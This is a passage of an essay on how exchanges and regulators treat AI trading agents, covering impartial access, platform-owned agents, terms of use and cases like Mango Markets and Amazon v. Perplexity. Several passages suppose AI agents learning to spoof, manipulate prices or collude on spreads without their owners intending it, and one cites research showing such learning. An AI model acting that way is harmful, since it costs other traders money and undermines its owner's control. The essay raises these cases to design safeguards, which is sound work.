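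One solution is to regulate the company that supplies the agent. In November 2026 the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in financial services. Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, rather than only give information, according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others later, as they gain new abilities. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that technology companies could come under financial regulation this way.

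If a company sells Ana a finished trading agent and the FCA authorises that company, a regulated firm is again behind the algorithm. But Ana can also put an agent together herself from a general-purpose model, an exchange's MCP server and a prompt she found online. Authorising developers will not help much in that case, because the agent doesn't really have a developer. The model provider didn't design the model to trade, the exchange supplied only the connection, and the author of the prompt may be anonymous.

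Rathi's October speech suggests how the FCA might approach such cases. According to EconoTimes, he said that threats from outside the area the FCA supervises can still damage markets inside it, so the regulator should consider which of its existing powers could help. For an agent like Ana's, those powers are most likely to reach the broker and the exchange, because the FCA already supervises many brokers and exchanges. A platform that attracts private agents should expect the regulator to look at it first when one of them causes trouble.

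Rathi also argued against responding with more rules. He said that legislation "responds too slowly" and preferred to focus on results, according to Lyon. He has a point, since a rule about today's agents may be useless in a year. But Ana, unlike a firm with a compliance department, can't work out for herself what a good result requires, so she needs someone to give her a tested default.

The platform is well placed to test new agents before admitting them. It could make each one trade for a few days in a simulated market, with a sudden price fall, a trading halt and a string of rejected orders, before activating its key for the real market. The agent could start with a maximum order of $500 and one message a second, and get higher limits after a month without serious errors. If its model changed, it would return to the lower limits. These restrictions should reflect risk, not simply the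 fact that the trader is software, because many platforms have a duty to give impartial access.

Someone also has to watch the agent. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm has staff on duty to respond. But Ana may be asleep when an alert reaches her phone, so the platform should pause the agent automatically if it loses, say, 20% of its balance in a day, and keep it paused until she has looked at what happened and chosen to restart it.

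## Treating agents, people and the platform's own traders fairly

Separate accounts, special interfaces and rewards for quoting prices all treat agents differently from a platform's other customers. Such an inducement is more likely to be reasonable than unfairly favourable if the platform publishes it, offers it to everyone who meets the same criteria, and requires something from recipients in return.

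American stock markets faced these questions when they competed for high-frequency traders, firms whose programs can send and cancel thousands of orders a second. Like AI agents, these traders brought volume and fees, and markets designed products to attract them.

### Is the offer published?

In January 2015 the SEC penalised EDGA and EDGX, two stock exchanges formerly owned by Direct Edge, over how they had described some of their order types. These order types determined how the exchanges adjusted a bid that they couldn't display at its original price. For example, if another exchange is offering shares at $10.01, American rules stop EDGX from displaying a bid at that price. According to the SEC, the exchanges' rules described one way of adjusting the bid when there were three, and the choice could affect an order's place in the queue. The exchanges gave full details only to some members,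 including high-frequency firms that had advised on how the orders should work. They paid $14 million, at the time the SEC's largest penalty against a stock exchange, without admitting or denying the findings.

The exchanges let slower traders use these order types too, but a member who didn't know how they worked couldn't choose between them or understand why other orders were getting ahead.

An agent platform could make the same mistake without hiding anything. It might explain a new order type fully in the tool descriptions that AI models read through its MCP server, but give it only one sentence on its website. Any customer could find the full explanation, though few people who trade by hand would know to look there. The platform should also publish that explanation where those people will see it, since they may be on the other side of the trade.

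An inaccurate rule is less unfair if everyone gets the same version. The mistake in Polymarket's worked example inconveniences every developer who relies on it. If staff noticed the mistake and told only their largest market makers, that would be favouritism.

### Is it open to everyone who qualifies?

Three days after the Direct Edge case, the SEC penalised the bank UBS over its dark pool, a private trading venue that doesn't display its orders. One of the venue's order types let traders set prices in fractions of a cent, although SEC rules required whole cents for most shares. If Carla bid $10.00 for 1,000 shares, another trader could get ahead of her by bidding $10.001, which would cost $1 more in total. The SEC found that UBS had promoted the order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency firms. UBS paid $14.4 million, including a $12 million penalty, also without admitting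 or denying the findings.

UBS had a second feature, which stopped selected orders from trading with fast traders. Only orders sent through UBS's own algorithms could use it, and UBS took about 30 months to tell all its customers about it. A platform might similarly want to let people refuse to trade with AI agents. This would protect Carla from some fast takers, though she would also lose access to agents' quotes. A platform that offers this choice should offer it to every customer, including those who don't use its own trading tools.

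It is harder to judge a condition that anyone may meet in theory but only software can meet in practice. In Kalshi's example of its market-maker payments, a firm had to keep its quotes open for 95% of every hour, so it could be absent for only three minutes. Nobody could do that by hand for a month. But the quotes are useful to somebody who wants to sell at three in the morning, so any firm that meets the condition should get the same payment. European venues already have to treat equal performance equally in their incentive schemes. A rule that paid only for quotes sent through the platform's MCP server would be much harder to defend, because an identical quote that Carla typed into the website would be just as useful to the person who traded against it.

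### Does the recipient owe anything in return?

In 2014 the City of Providence, Rhode Island, and other investors sued several American stock exchanges. They objected to faster private data feeds, complex order types, and space for traders' computers beside the exchanges' own. They argued that by selling these products, the exchanges had helped high-frequency firms profit at ordinary investors' expense.

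A district judge dismissed the case in 2015. An appeals court revived it in 2017, holding that exchanges are immune from such lawsuits when they act as regulators but not when they sell products like these. It also held that the investors had adequately alleged a manipulative scheme. In March 2022 the district judge excluded the investors' expert evidence. Without it, the investors couldn't show that the products had harmed them, so the judge ruled for the exchanges. After eight years, the exchanges had paid no damages, and the courts had not decided whether selling speed in this way was fair.

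When an agent traded against Carla's out-of-date order and cost her $49, she also couldn't tell whether it had paid for a faster data feed or would have reached the order first without one. The platform has the records to find out, so it should compare slow traders' losses before and after it starts selling a faster service.

Not every inducement needs a duty attached. If a platform gives each new customer $20, the platform pays for it and nobody else is worse off. But giving one trader a place at the front of the queue moves back whoever was there before, and a faster feed can disadvantage people with orders in the book. Paying the platform for that advantage doesn't compensate them, whereas a market maker who promises to keep quoting during a crisis gives other traders something in return. What a recipient owes therefore matters most when the inducement leaves other traders worse off.

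Kalshi's refund of trading fees to members who settle their own trades is a difficult example. These members may save Kalshi some work, and it could reasonably charge them less for that. But the refund also helped them exploit Kalshi's paid market maker, and it didn't require them to quote prices. A discount equal to the settlement costs they saved Kalshi would be easier to justify than a refund of the whole fee.

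### What Regulation 38.151 requires

For derivatives exchanges, including licensed prediction markets, the main American rule on fair treatment is CFTC Regulation 38.151. CFTC (2012) adopted it as part of a wider set of rules for exchanges after the financial crisis. It protects an exchange's members, other people with trading privileges, and *independent software vendors*, companies that supply software for using the exchange. As CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026) summarises the regulation, the exchange must give all of them impartial access to its markets and services. This has two parts:

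- The criteria for access must be impartial and transparent, and the exchange must apply them without discrimination.
- Fee structures must be comparable for participants who receive equal access or services.

"Comparable" allows different prices. When the CFTC adopted the rule, it said that an exchange could have legitimate business reasons to charge different groups different fees, and that access should depend on a participant's financial and operational soundness. An exchange can therefore charge a market maker less in return for quoting duties, but it should give every firm that accepts the same duties the same terms.

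The regulation also requires an exchange to make participants accept its jurisdiction before they trade, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Access requirements*. An AI agent has no legal capacity to agree to this, so the person whose account it uses must do so.

### The CFTC's November 2026 interpretation

On 5 November 2026 the CFTC published its reading of part (b) of the regulation, which covers impartial access. Judging by the title and date, this is almost certainly the document that the regulation-tracking site PRIA lists as "DCM Impartial Access Requirements" (Federal Register number 2026-22863, dated 10 November). DCM stands for designated contract market.

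The document is mainly about geography. Halvorsen (2026) explains in *CFTC impartial-access order lands in state-ban fight* that exchanges had 30 days to stop restricting customers by state or tell the CFTC why they couldn't. They also had to make sure that brokers and other companies connecting customers to the exchanges weren't impeding access. Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said that derivatives markets "must operate on a uniform basis at a national scale". The 30 days, counted from the announcement, ended on 5 December.

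The CFTC's announcement is legally an interpretation with accompanying guidance, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Issues Interpretation on Impartial Access Requirements for Contract Markets* (2026), though some headlines called it an order. An interpretation explains how an agency reads an existing rule without changing the rule's wording, and an agency can usually issue one without first asking for public comment. A court can reject it, but an exchange that ignores it risks an enforcement case. The CFTC said it would consider the facts of each case before enforcing, according to Basis Desk's *CFTC Orders DCMs to Remove Geographic Restrictions* (2026), an AI-written summary of the announcement.

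The interpretation puts some exchanges in a difficult position, because several states treat sports contracts as illegal gambling. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission on a collision course with courts* (2026) reports that rulings and orders involving New York, Michigan, Connecticut and California had required platforms to block customers from these contracts. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, accused the CFTC of unlawfully telling firms to defy the courts. The CFTC had already relied on impartial access in arguing that federal law overrides state gambling rules, according to Orrick's *Battle Lines Harden Over Prediction Markets* (2026). An exchange under a court order can cite that order to the CFTC as its reason for keeping restrictions, and it would be reckless to drop them without going back to the court.

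The immediate changes for AI agents are small. If an exchange stops blocking a state, people there can use agents on the same terms as anyone else. If it has to keep a block, it should check where the agent's owner is, because the agent may run on a server in another state.

The CFTC described the regulation as requiring "competitive, open, fair and impartial access", but the operative text says only "impartial". The CFTC's wording could matter more in future, because an agent developer refused an interface might argue that the exchange wasn't open, even if it had refused every other developer too.

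### Can an exchange bar agents, or favour them?

Regulation 38.151 doesn't mention AI agents, and an agent is not a member, a person with trading privileges or a software vendor. An exchange that bans agents therefore doesn't exclude anyone the rule protects, but it restricts how they trade. The company that builds an agent has a better claim to protection, because it may well count as an independent software vendor.

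A ban on all automated trading would treat everyone alike, but few exchanges could survive it, because professional market makers use automation too. An exchange is more likely to allow professional firms' algorithms and ban private customers' agents. It could defend this rule by saying that the firms test their software and have staff to watch it, but that is a reason to require testing and supervision. If Ana can show that her agent has both, the exchange will struggle to justify refusing her.

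| Exchange's rule | How easy it is to defend | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every new automated account starts with low limits | Fairly easy | The limits address a risk and rise with experience |
| Private customers may not use agents at all | Hard | Some private agents may be as well controlled as a firm's |
| Anyone who keeps quotes open all day earns a reward | Easy | A person who somehow managed it would be paid too |
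| Agents pay lower fees than people for the same orders | Hard | Both receive the same service |
| One chosen AI company gets faster market data | Very hard | Its rivals are denied an equal service |

The exchange might defend lower fees for agents by showing that orders sent through the API cost less to handle. It would then have to give the same discount to a person using a simple script, because the saving comes from using the API.

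The regulation also requires an exchange to suspend or bar someone only under rules that it enforces impartially. If it stops Ana's agent after three serious errors, it should stop its biggest market maker's software after three similar errors. That may be expensive, and more so if the exchange owns the market maker.

### When an exchange owns a trader

Exchanges have long been linked to clearing houses, which settle trades, but sharing an owner with a market maker is newer. Kalshi, for example, has had an affiliate called Kalshi Trading that makes markets on its exchange. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains that existing CFTC rules generally permit such relationships, subject to broad principles about conflicts of interest and fair access. The dangers the firm lists include giving the affiliate better access, letting it see private information and enforcing the rules less strictly against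 it.

The CFTC first asked for comments on these arrangements in 2023. Its August 2026 proposal said that common ownership might benefit markets, but that an exchange might not properly enforce its rules against a firm in its own group. According to Willkie's *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures* (2026), the proposal would let affiliated brokers that trade for customers keep operating, with safeguards. It would by default ban affiliated firms that trade with their own money from the exchange, except for market makers that meet certain conditions.

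The most important of those conditions is that any incentive programme for the affiliate must include the quoting duties described earlier, so the affiliate could earn rewards for supplying liquidity but not simply for belonging to the same group as the exchange.

The safeguards include physically separate offices and monitoring for unauthorised access to information by the affiliate. The exchange and the affiliate couldn't share staff, with limited exceptions for administration and protecting computer systems. Each exchange could design its own procedures. The proposal also covers who sits on exchange boards, the committees that oversee regulation and the panels that discipline traders. Nearly all the duties would fall on the exchange or another registered company such as a clearing house, according to Willkie, so an exchange couldn't leave compliance to its trading affiliate.

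There are good arguments both that the conditions are too strict and that the exception is too broad. A new exchange may need customers to attract outside market makers, and a market maker to attract customers. An affiliate can solve this problem, but the conditions would make that more expensive. On the other hand, making markets is the main reason an exchange would want its own trading firm, so the exception could allow most of the arrangements that worry people. Quoting duties would make the affiliate more useful to other traders, but they wouldn't stop it from using private information to choose its quotes.

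The case for the exception is strongest in a market's first months. An exchange could limit the affiliate to new contracts and publish a date or a level of outside liquidity at which the affiliate will withdraw. The CFTC took comments until 5 October and may change the proposal before adopting it.

### A platform's own AI agent

An exchange might run an AI agent to make its quiet markets look busier, to earn trading profits, or to serve customers. Under the CFTC's proposal, the agent's treatment would depend mainly on whose money it used and what it did with that money. Calling the exchange's affiliate a technology company instead of a trading firm shouldn't matter.

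| Affiliate's agent | Likely treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Trades customers' money through an affiliated broker | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Makes markets with the group's money | Allowed only if it meets the market-maker conditions |
| Takes other people's orders with the group's money | Banned |

Charging the exchange's own agent the same fees as its rivals would not put them on an equal footing. On a round trip at a 20-cent spread, Ana's $12 in fees turned a $2 gain into a $10 loss. An agent owned by the exchange could pay the same $12, but the money would stay within the exchange's group, leaving the group $2 ahead. At those rates, Ana needs a spread of more than $1.20 to make a profit, and the exchange's agent can undercut her at any lower spread. This helps Ben, who gets a better price as long as the agent keeps quoting. But if Ana and the other outsiders leave, the agent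 can widen its spread again.

Rewards have the same problem. Suppose agent A is the only outside market maker in a $1,000 daily pool like Polymarket's, and the platform owns a second agent that copies A's quotes. A would get $500 instead of the whole pool, and the other $500 would go back to the platform's group, so the platform could advertise $1,000 while paying outsiders only half of it. The platform should exclude its own agent from any shared pool, or at least advertise only what outsiders can earn.

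The platform's knowledge of its customers is even more dangerous. Suppose Ana protects herself by setting a limit of 60 cents per contract on her agent's API key. The market price is 51 cents, and the platform's agent is the only seller. If that agent could see Ana's limit, which reveals the most she is willing to pay, it could ask for 60 cents and take an extra $90 on 1,000 contracts.

Separate offices won't prevent this if the platform has trained its agent on customers' private orders, because the agent keeps what it learned. The platform should keep private orders, account identities and key settings out of both its agent's training data and its live data, and record which data it used. An outside auditor could then check the record, and could also change the private settings on some test accounts to see whether the prices the agent offers them change.

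The platform also has to be willing to stop its own agent. If the agent supplies most of the quotes on an obscure contract, switching it off could make the market look inactive, so staff responsible for trading revenue should not make that decision. The agent should face the same automatic limits as other traders' agents, and the people who can shut it down should report to directors with no role in the trading business.

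If the platform published its agent's account name, total share of trading and results after a delay, customers could judge whether they were mostly trading against the platform. Ruling out collusion would be harder. Even without seeing private data, the platform's agent might learn to keep spreads wide alongside outside agents, and the platform would profit from failing to notice. The platform could ask an independent firm to run the forced price-cut test on its agent.

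A platform that needs liquidity only at the start could more simply use Robin Hanson's formula for prediction markets. The formula sets prices using only what people have bought and sold, so a market maker that follows it can't use private information or quote one customer a worse price than another. But it would still trade with the platform's money, so a licensed exchange would need to check how the CFTC's final rule treated it.

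The EU is stricter about crypto. Under MiCA, a company that runs a crypto trading platform may not trade on it with its own money, so it couldn't run an agent of this kind even as a market maker. Job and shopping platforms usually have no such rule, but they can learn a great deal about their customers and control which offers they see. If a platform enters its own agent in that market, it should tell the people who deal with the agent that the platform runs it, and rank the agent's offers by the same published criteria as everyone else's.

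## Writing terms of use for agents

Most of the rules suggested so far, from order limits to delayed rewards, bind an agent's owner only if the platform includes them in terms of use that the owner accepts.

### Four sets of rules compared

CME's rulebook was designed for professional futures traders. CME's *Enforcement of Rules* covers who is responsible for a breach and how the exchange can punish them, and CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) explains Rule 575, its main rule against disruptive trading. The rulebook of Polymarket's American exchange, a licensed prediction market, has separate rules on authorised users, incentive programmes and limits on liability, but federal law sets much of what such a rulebook must contain.

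The two crypto exchanges address AI agents directly. OKX (2026) covers them in a detailed API agreement. Crypto.com published a short notice, *Crypto.com Exchange AI Agent Skill Now Available*, when it released a file of instructions for agents on how to use its API.

| | CME | Polymarket's US exchange | OKX | Crypto.com's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are agents allowed? | Yes, under the same rules as other traders | Federal rules allow them, but the exchange must check every electronic order | Yes, for reading data, trading and closing positions | Yes, for reading data and trading |
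| Who is bound by their acts? | Whoever starts the trade and whoever benefits from it | The trader, under the same federal law as at CME | The account's owner, as if they had acted by hand | The customer is responsible for third-party tools |
| What conduct is forbidden? | Misleading orders, overloading systems and reckless disruption | Wash trading, manipulation and other abuses that federal rules make exchanges ban | Setting up an agent with the intent or foreseeable effect of manipulating a market, among other things | Not covered |
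| What liability does the platform disclaim? | Rule 578 limits its liability and excludes warranties | The rulebook limits its liability | Losses from agents' orders and malfunctions, and from errors in OKX's own instructions for agents | Losses from third-party bots and tools |
| When may it suspend? | At once, to protect the exchange, with a right to a hearing | Only under rules that it enforces impartially | Without notice, for reasons that include reasonable suspicion | Not covered |

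OKX also bars owners from authorising an agent to change security settings, alter identity records, pass its authority to someone else without OKX's consent, or accept new terms on the owner's behalf.

OKX's agreement also requires customers to obey their AI provider's terms, which narrows what it permits. If a provider forbids fully automated trading without human oversight, a customer who does it anyway breaks OKX's agreement too.

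### Making the owner answerable

OKX treats every API call from Ana's agent as her own instruction. Because she set the agent up, it also treats her as having "verified, reviewed, and confirmed" the logic of each trade. Nobody can verify that logic for a language model that may act differently tomorrow. The clause makes more sense as a decision about who pays for mistakes than as a description of what Ana did.

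CME's rules bind even customers who have never signed anything with the exchange. Under Rule 418, anyone who starts a trade there, directly or through a broker, agrees to the rules, and so does anyone for whose benefit the trade is made. Penalties can include fines of up to $5 million per violation, giving up profits and compensating the people harmed.

Rule 433 adds *strict liability*, or liability without fault, for the acts of agents. If an employee manipulates a price at work, CME treats the firm as having done it too, however carefully the firm supervised that employee. The rule repeats a section of the Commodity Exchange Act, so the same principle applies on a licensed prediction market.

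Software less clearly counts as an agent in this sense, because the rule covers an "official, agent, or other Person" acting within the scope of their "employment or office", and a program has neither. Mondaq's *Risk Desk Editor Examines Strict Liability Rules of the CME* reports John Sodergreen's view that firms could still be strictly liable for failing to supervise automated systems that manipulate or disrupt trading. CME may not have to decide whether software is an agent, because Rule 575 applies to anyone who enters an order or causes its entry.

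### Forbidding conduct that nobody intended

Strict liability is less useful when the offence depends on intent, as spoofing does under Rule 575. Rule 433 attributes an employee's deliberate spoofing to the firm, but if Ana's agent learns to spoof without her knowledge, there may be no human intent to attribute.

CME can still act against her. It may infer intent from a pattern of orders, and it also forbids entering orders with reckless disregard for their effect on the market. It uses a court's definition of recklessness as conduct that "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that the person must almost certainly have known what they were doing. Leaving an agent running after a warning could well meet that definition.

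An accidental order doesn't break Rule 575. But traders must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and limit errors. If they don't, they may break that rule or Rule 432.W, which requires diligent supervision. When CME investigates, it may consider whether a trader followed industry best practice in testing and monitoring automated systems. A private person who set up an agent over a weekend could find that standard hard to meet.

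New guidance, effective from 13 August 2026, also prohibits "intentionally, systematically, or recklessly" sending network messages that don't meet the technical specifications. Because the guidance includes "systematically", if an agent wrote its own connection code and kept sending badly formed messages all night, CME might not have to show that the agent's owner wanted or expected this.

OKX's agreement goes further by prohibiting customers from setting up an agent with the "foreseeable effect" of wash trading or other manipulation, whatever they intended. This suits agents better than a test based only on intent. But it could also put a careful owner in breach. Researchers have shown that profit-seeking agents can learn to manipulate markets, so OKX could call almost any such case foreseeable.

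Some of OKX's other rules are hard to obey. Customers may not use an agent trained on important non-public information, but they can't inspect a commercial model's training data. They must also tell OKX within 24 hours of learning that the model has materially changed. These notices would help OKX trace a faulty update, but only if the model provider announces the update.

### Suspending an account

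CME's chief regulatory officer can bar a trader immediately if there are substantial reasons to think it necessary to protect the exchange. CME must then promptly explain why and for how long, and the trader has ten business days to ask for a hearing. The ban continues in the meantime. The initial ban can last up to 60 days, and CME can extend it once by up to 60 more. To continue the ban beyond 120 days, CME needs the trader's agreement or an emergency decision by its disciplinary committee.

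OKX can suspend API access without notice if it reasonably suspects manipulation, if a customer breaks any of its terms, or for several other reasons. Its API agreement doesn't limit how long a suspension can last or require OKX to explain it, though customers can use the dispute procedure in OKX's general terms.

Terminating an agent's API access doesn't necessarily cancel its open orders. Suppose OKX ends access while Ana's agent has an open order to buy 1,000 tokens at $99.90. The agent can no longer cancel it. If bad news then lowers the price to $95, other traders will sell to her at $99.90 and she will lose $4,900. OKX accepts no responsibility for this, so Ana must cancel the order herself or hope that OKX does.

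### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A disclaimer is an agreement about who bears a loss. Suppose OKX publishes a *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, and the instructions contain a mistake. Ana's agent follows them and buys 1,000 tokens instead of ten, and Ana loses $5,000. OKX provides Skills "as is", requires customers to test them before trading with real money, and specifically excludes liability for errors in them, so under the agreement Ana bears the loss.

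The disclaimer in Crypto.com's notice is narrower. It covers third-party tools, bots and services that connect through the API, and doesn't mention mistakes in Crypto.com's own file. The exchange's general terms might still exclude liability for losses from such mistakes.

A platform's disclaimer may not fully protect it, even against its own customers. OKX excludes liability only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", and the law often sets limits. In the EU and Britain, unfair terms don't bind consumers. British law also requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care, a duty they can't contract out of. American courts often refuse to enforce disclaimers for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, although this varies by state. A disclaimer will therefore probably protect a platform better against a trading firm than against Ana.

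Exchange rulebooks also have to protect some legal rights. CME requires members to use its own procedures, including arbitration, before suing. But it expressly preserves an individual's right to use the reparations procedure under the Commodity Exchange Act to claim compensation from registered firms that break the law.

Regulators aren't parties to the contract, so the terms Ana accepts can't limit their powers. If an exchange has a legal duty to look for manipulation and fails to do so, a regulator can penalise the exchange even if its terms make customers responsible for everything their agents do.

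OKX requires customers to *indemnify* it, or repay its losses, if activity on their accounts leads to regulatory action. But an indemnity only helps if the customer can pay. If a regulator fined the exchange $1 million over Ana's account and she had $2,000, the exchange would still lose $998,000. A court might also refuse to let the exchange recover a penalty for its own failings.

A disclaimer doesn't bind people who never accepted it either. Suppose Erin has no account with OKX but owns a contract elsewhere that pays out according to OKX's price for a token. Ana's agent pushes that price down and Erin loses $3,000. Erin never accepted OKX's disclaimer, so it can't limit any claim she has against the exchange, but she would still need a legal ground for the claim and proof that OKX's conduct caused her loss.

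If Ben has an OKX account and loses money trading against Ana's agent, however, his own agreement limits what he can claim from OKX. It probably doesn't protect Ana from his claims, because it excludes OKX's liability, not hers.

### Mango Markets and the cost of silence

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto trading platform that ran largely on computer code. He did it in four steps:

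1. He opened two accounts and had one sell the other contracts that would gain value if the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, went up. They covered about 480 million tokens.
2. He bought MNGO on other exchanges, where little of it traded, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour.
3. Mango's software counted the paper profit on his contracts as collateral for loans. Every ten-cent rise in the price added about $48 million.
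4. He borrowed other users' cryptocurrency against that collateral and withdrew it. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving collateral worth far less than the loans.

Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set aside the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports.

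The lack of terms mattered only to the third charge. The judge set aside the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the evidence didn't connect those crimes closely enough to New York, where prosecutors had brought the case. Better terms would probably not have changed that.

Wire fraud requires a lie about something important, and the judge found that Eisenberg hadn't told Mango such a lie. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes much of the judge's reasoning. Mango had no terms of service and hadn't asked borrowers to promise repayment. The judge wrote that "there was just the word 'borrow'", which Mango could have replaced with "access collateral" without changing what the button did. Eisenberg also hadn't lied about his collateral, because the software measured its value automatically.

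Prosecutors appealed, and the appeal still appears to be undecided. In a filing on 22 December 2025, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also pointed to Mango's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. In their view, fraud doesn't require a written contract, and lending software is no different from the programs banks use to approve loans.

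Prosecutors may win, but Mango could have made their argument much easier with one sentence requiring borrowers to promise to repay and to confirm that they hadn't manipulated the price of their collateral. Prosecutors could then have pointed to a specific false statement. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) makes a similar point about young crypto companies that lack the standard terms of established financial institutions.

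The judge didn't accept that anything the code allows is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functions can help define what its users may expect from one another. But those functions didn't excuse what Eisenberg did to MNGO's price on other exchanges. The judge assessed that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

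A written promise wouldn't have stopped someone willing to break it. A low limit on loans against MNGO would have protected Mango's users better, because the token was easy to manipulate. Platforms need both, especially if agents can borrow. An agent may see only a function called "borrow" and a line of description, and its owner may never visit the page where the rules appear. The platform should get the owner's promise before it gives the agent a key that can borrow.

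### Keeping agents out

Some platforms use their terms to exclude agents. In February 2026 eBay changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents" and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. An agent that waits for its owner to press "buy" doesn't place unreviewed orders, but it might still break the agreement, because the new wording is part of a broader ban on automated access.

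A ban like this gives eBay a reason to suspend a customer who uses an agent. It is harder to enforce against the company that built the agent, which may have no contract with eBay. Amazon tried to solve that problem with a law against computer hacking.

Amazon's opponent was Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had said before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California law.

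In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant off Amazon while the case continued. Search Engine Journal reports that she treated the customer's consent and Amazon's authorisation as separate requirements. A customer could give Comet a password, but Comet still needed Amazon's permission to use it.

The appeals court put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August, in an opinion by Judge Smith (2026), *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's holding that when a customer gives the assistant a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", so Perplexity had probably not accessed them. The court also thought the order would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology, according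 to Retail Insight Network.

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the court sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings. The court also left open whether an AI company might be liable on other grounds. The result could be different for a more independent agent, since Comet's assistant acts only when a user directs it. An agent that chose and bought things for weeks from its developer's servers would be harder to describe as the user.

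The ruling makes a platform's contract with its own customers more important. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call the ruling an early guide to the legal options of retailers dealing with other companies' agents. If the customer is the one using the site, the platform can hold the customer to its terms, and OKX treats an agent's orders the same way. But a retailer that suspends customers for using a popular shopping assistant loses sales, whereas Amazon's original court order would have stopped the assistant without punishing any customer.

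Restrictive terms also work only if the platform can recognise an agent. Perplexity had little reason to label its assistant when Amazon intended to block it. A platform that welcomes agents can make disclosure worthwhile, for example by paying agent rewards only to separate agent accounts.

### Clauses for a platform that invites agents

A platform's terms for agents should cover at least the following.

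- **What agents may do.** The platform should list the permitted actions and name the few that only a person may take, such as changing security settings. Customers then don't have to guess whether an API that accepts an agent's orders also gives it permission to trade. The definition should cover simple scripts as well as language models, because the platform often can't tell them apart.

- **Who owns the orders.** Orders sent with a customer's key should bind the customer, even if the agent made a mistake. The person on the other side needs to know that the trade will stand, and the customer chose the agent. The clause should make an exception for orders that the platform accepts after the customer has disabled the key, since the customer can't do any more to stop them.

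- **What is forbidden, and what follows.** The terms should let the platform withhold a reward without proving intent, but reserve fines and bans for owners who acted deliberately or recklessly, or ignored a warning. OKX's "foreseeable effect" test would be fair for withholding a reward, but harsh as a reason to close the account of someone who had taken sensible precautions.

- **Promises that the platform relies on.** An owner whose agent can borrow should promise to repay, and everyone should promise not to manipulate a price that determines a loan or payout. These promises belong in the terms that owners accept, because a court may give less weight to a help page, as happened with Mango's user guide.

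- **News about the agent.** Owners should report serious malfunctions and any change of model that they know about, so that staff can warn other people using the same model. The platform shouldn't punish owners for changes that the model provider never announced.

- **Responsibility for the platform's own tools.** The platform should accept at least limited liability for errors in its Skills, tool descriptions and MCP server. It wrote them and can correct them for everyone at once, while a thousand customers would each have to find the same mistake. It could cap the amount at, say, $10,000 per customer. Ana would then recover the $5,000 she lost through the faulty Skill, and the platform could budget for its largest possible bill.

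- **Suspension.** The platform needs the right to stop an agent immediately. It should then give reasons, unless the law forbids it, and offer a prompt review with a time limit like CME's. The terms should also settle what happens to open orders. Cancelling them is the safest default, because the agent can no longer respond to news.

- **Withholding rewards.** The terms should set out how long the platform may hold back a reward while it checks for fake activity, and how the owner can appeal. CME also makes anyone who misses the deadline for a disciplinary fine ineligible for its incentive programmes until they pay. This is a useful rule to copy, because otherwise a platform could be paying someone who owes it money.

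- **Changes to the terms.** OKX doesn't let an agent accept new terms, but it treats continued use after notice of a change as acceptance. An agent that trades overnight could therefore commit its owner to terms that the owner hasn't read. For important changes, the platform should ask the owner to log in and accept. If the owner hasn't done so by a stated date, it should stop the agent from opening new positions but let it close existing ones.

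## Who answers when a rewarded agent does harm

Platforms usually write their terms so that an agent's owner bears the cost of its mistakes. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that Robinhood says customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what those agents do. This seems fair when a platform only allows agents, but it is harder to defend when the platform paid for the behaviour that caused the harm, especially if the person who lost money had nothing to do with the agent.

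### The argument for a duty

The case for making the platform answer as well has four premises:

1. The platform chose the incentive.
2. The harm was a foreseeable response to that incentive.
3. The platform could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.
4. The people harmed could not easily have protected themselves.

If all four are true, the platform owes it to those people to prevent the harm, or to repair it if prevention fails. The principle is that someone who creates a risk for their own benefit shouldn't leave others to bear it when an easy precaution would have removed it. Suppose a pizza chain pays its drivers a bonus for every delivery within 15 minutes, and one of them runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Most people would blame the driver, and many would blame the chain too. Likewise, the platform doesn't have to be the only one at fault to have this duty.

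### Objections to the argument

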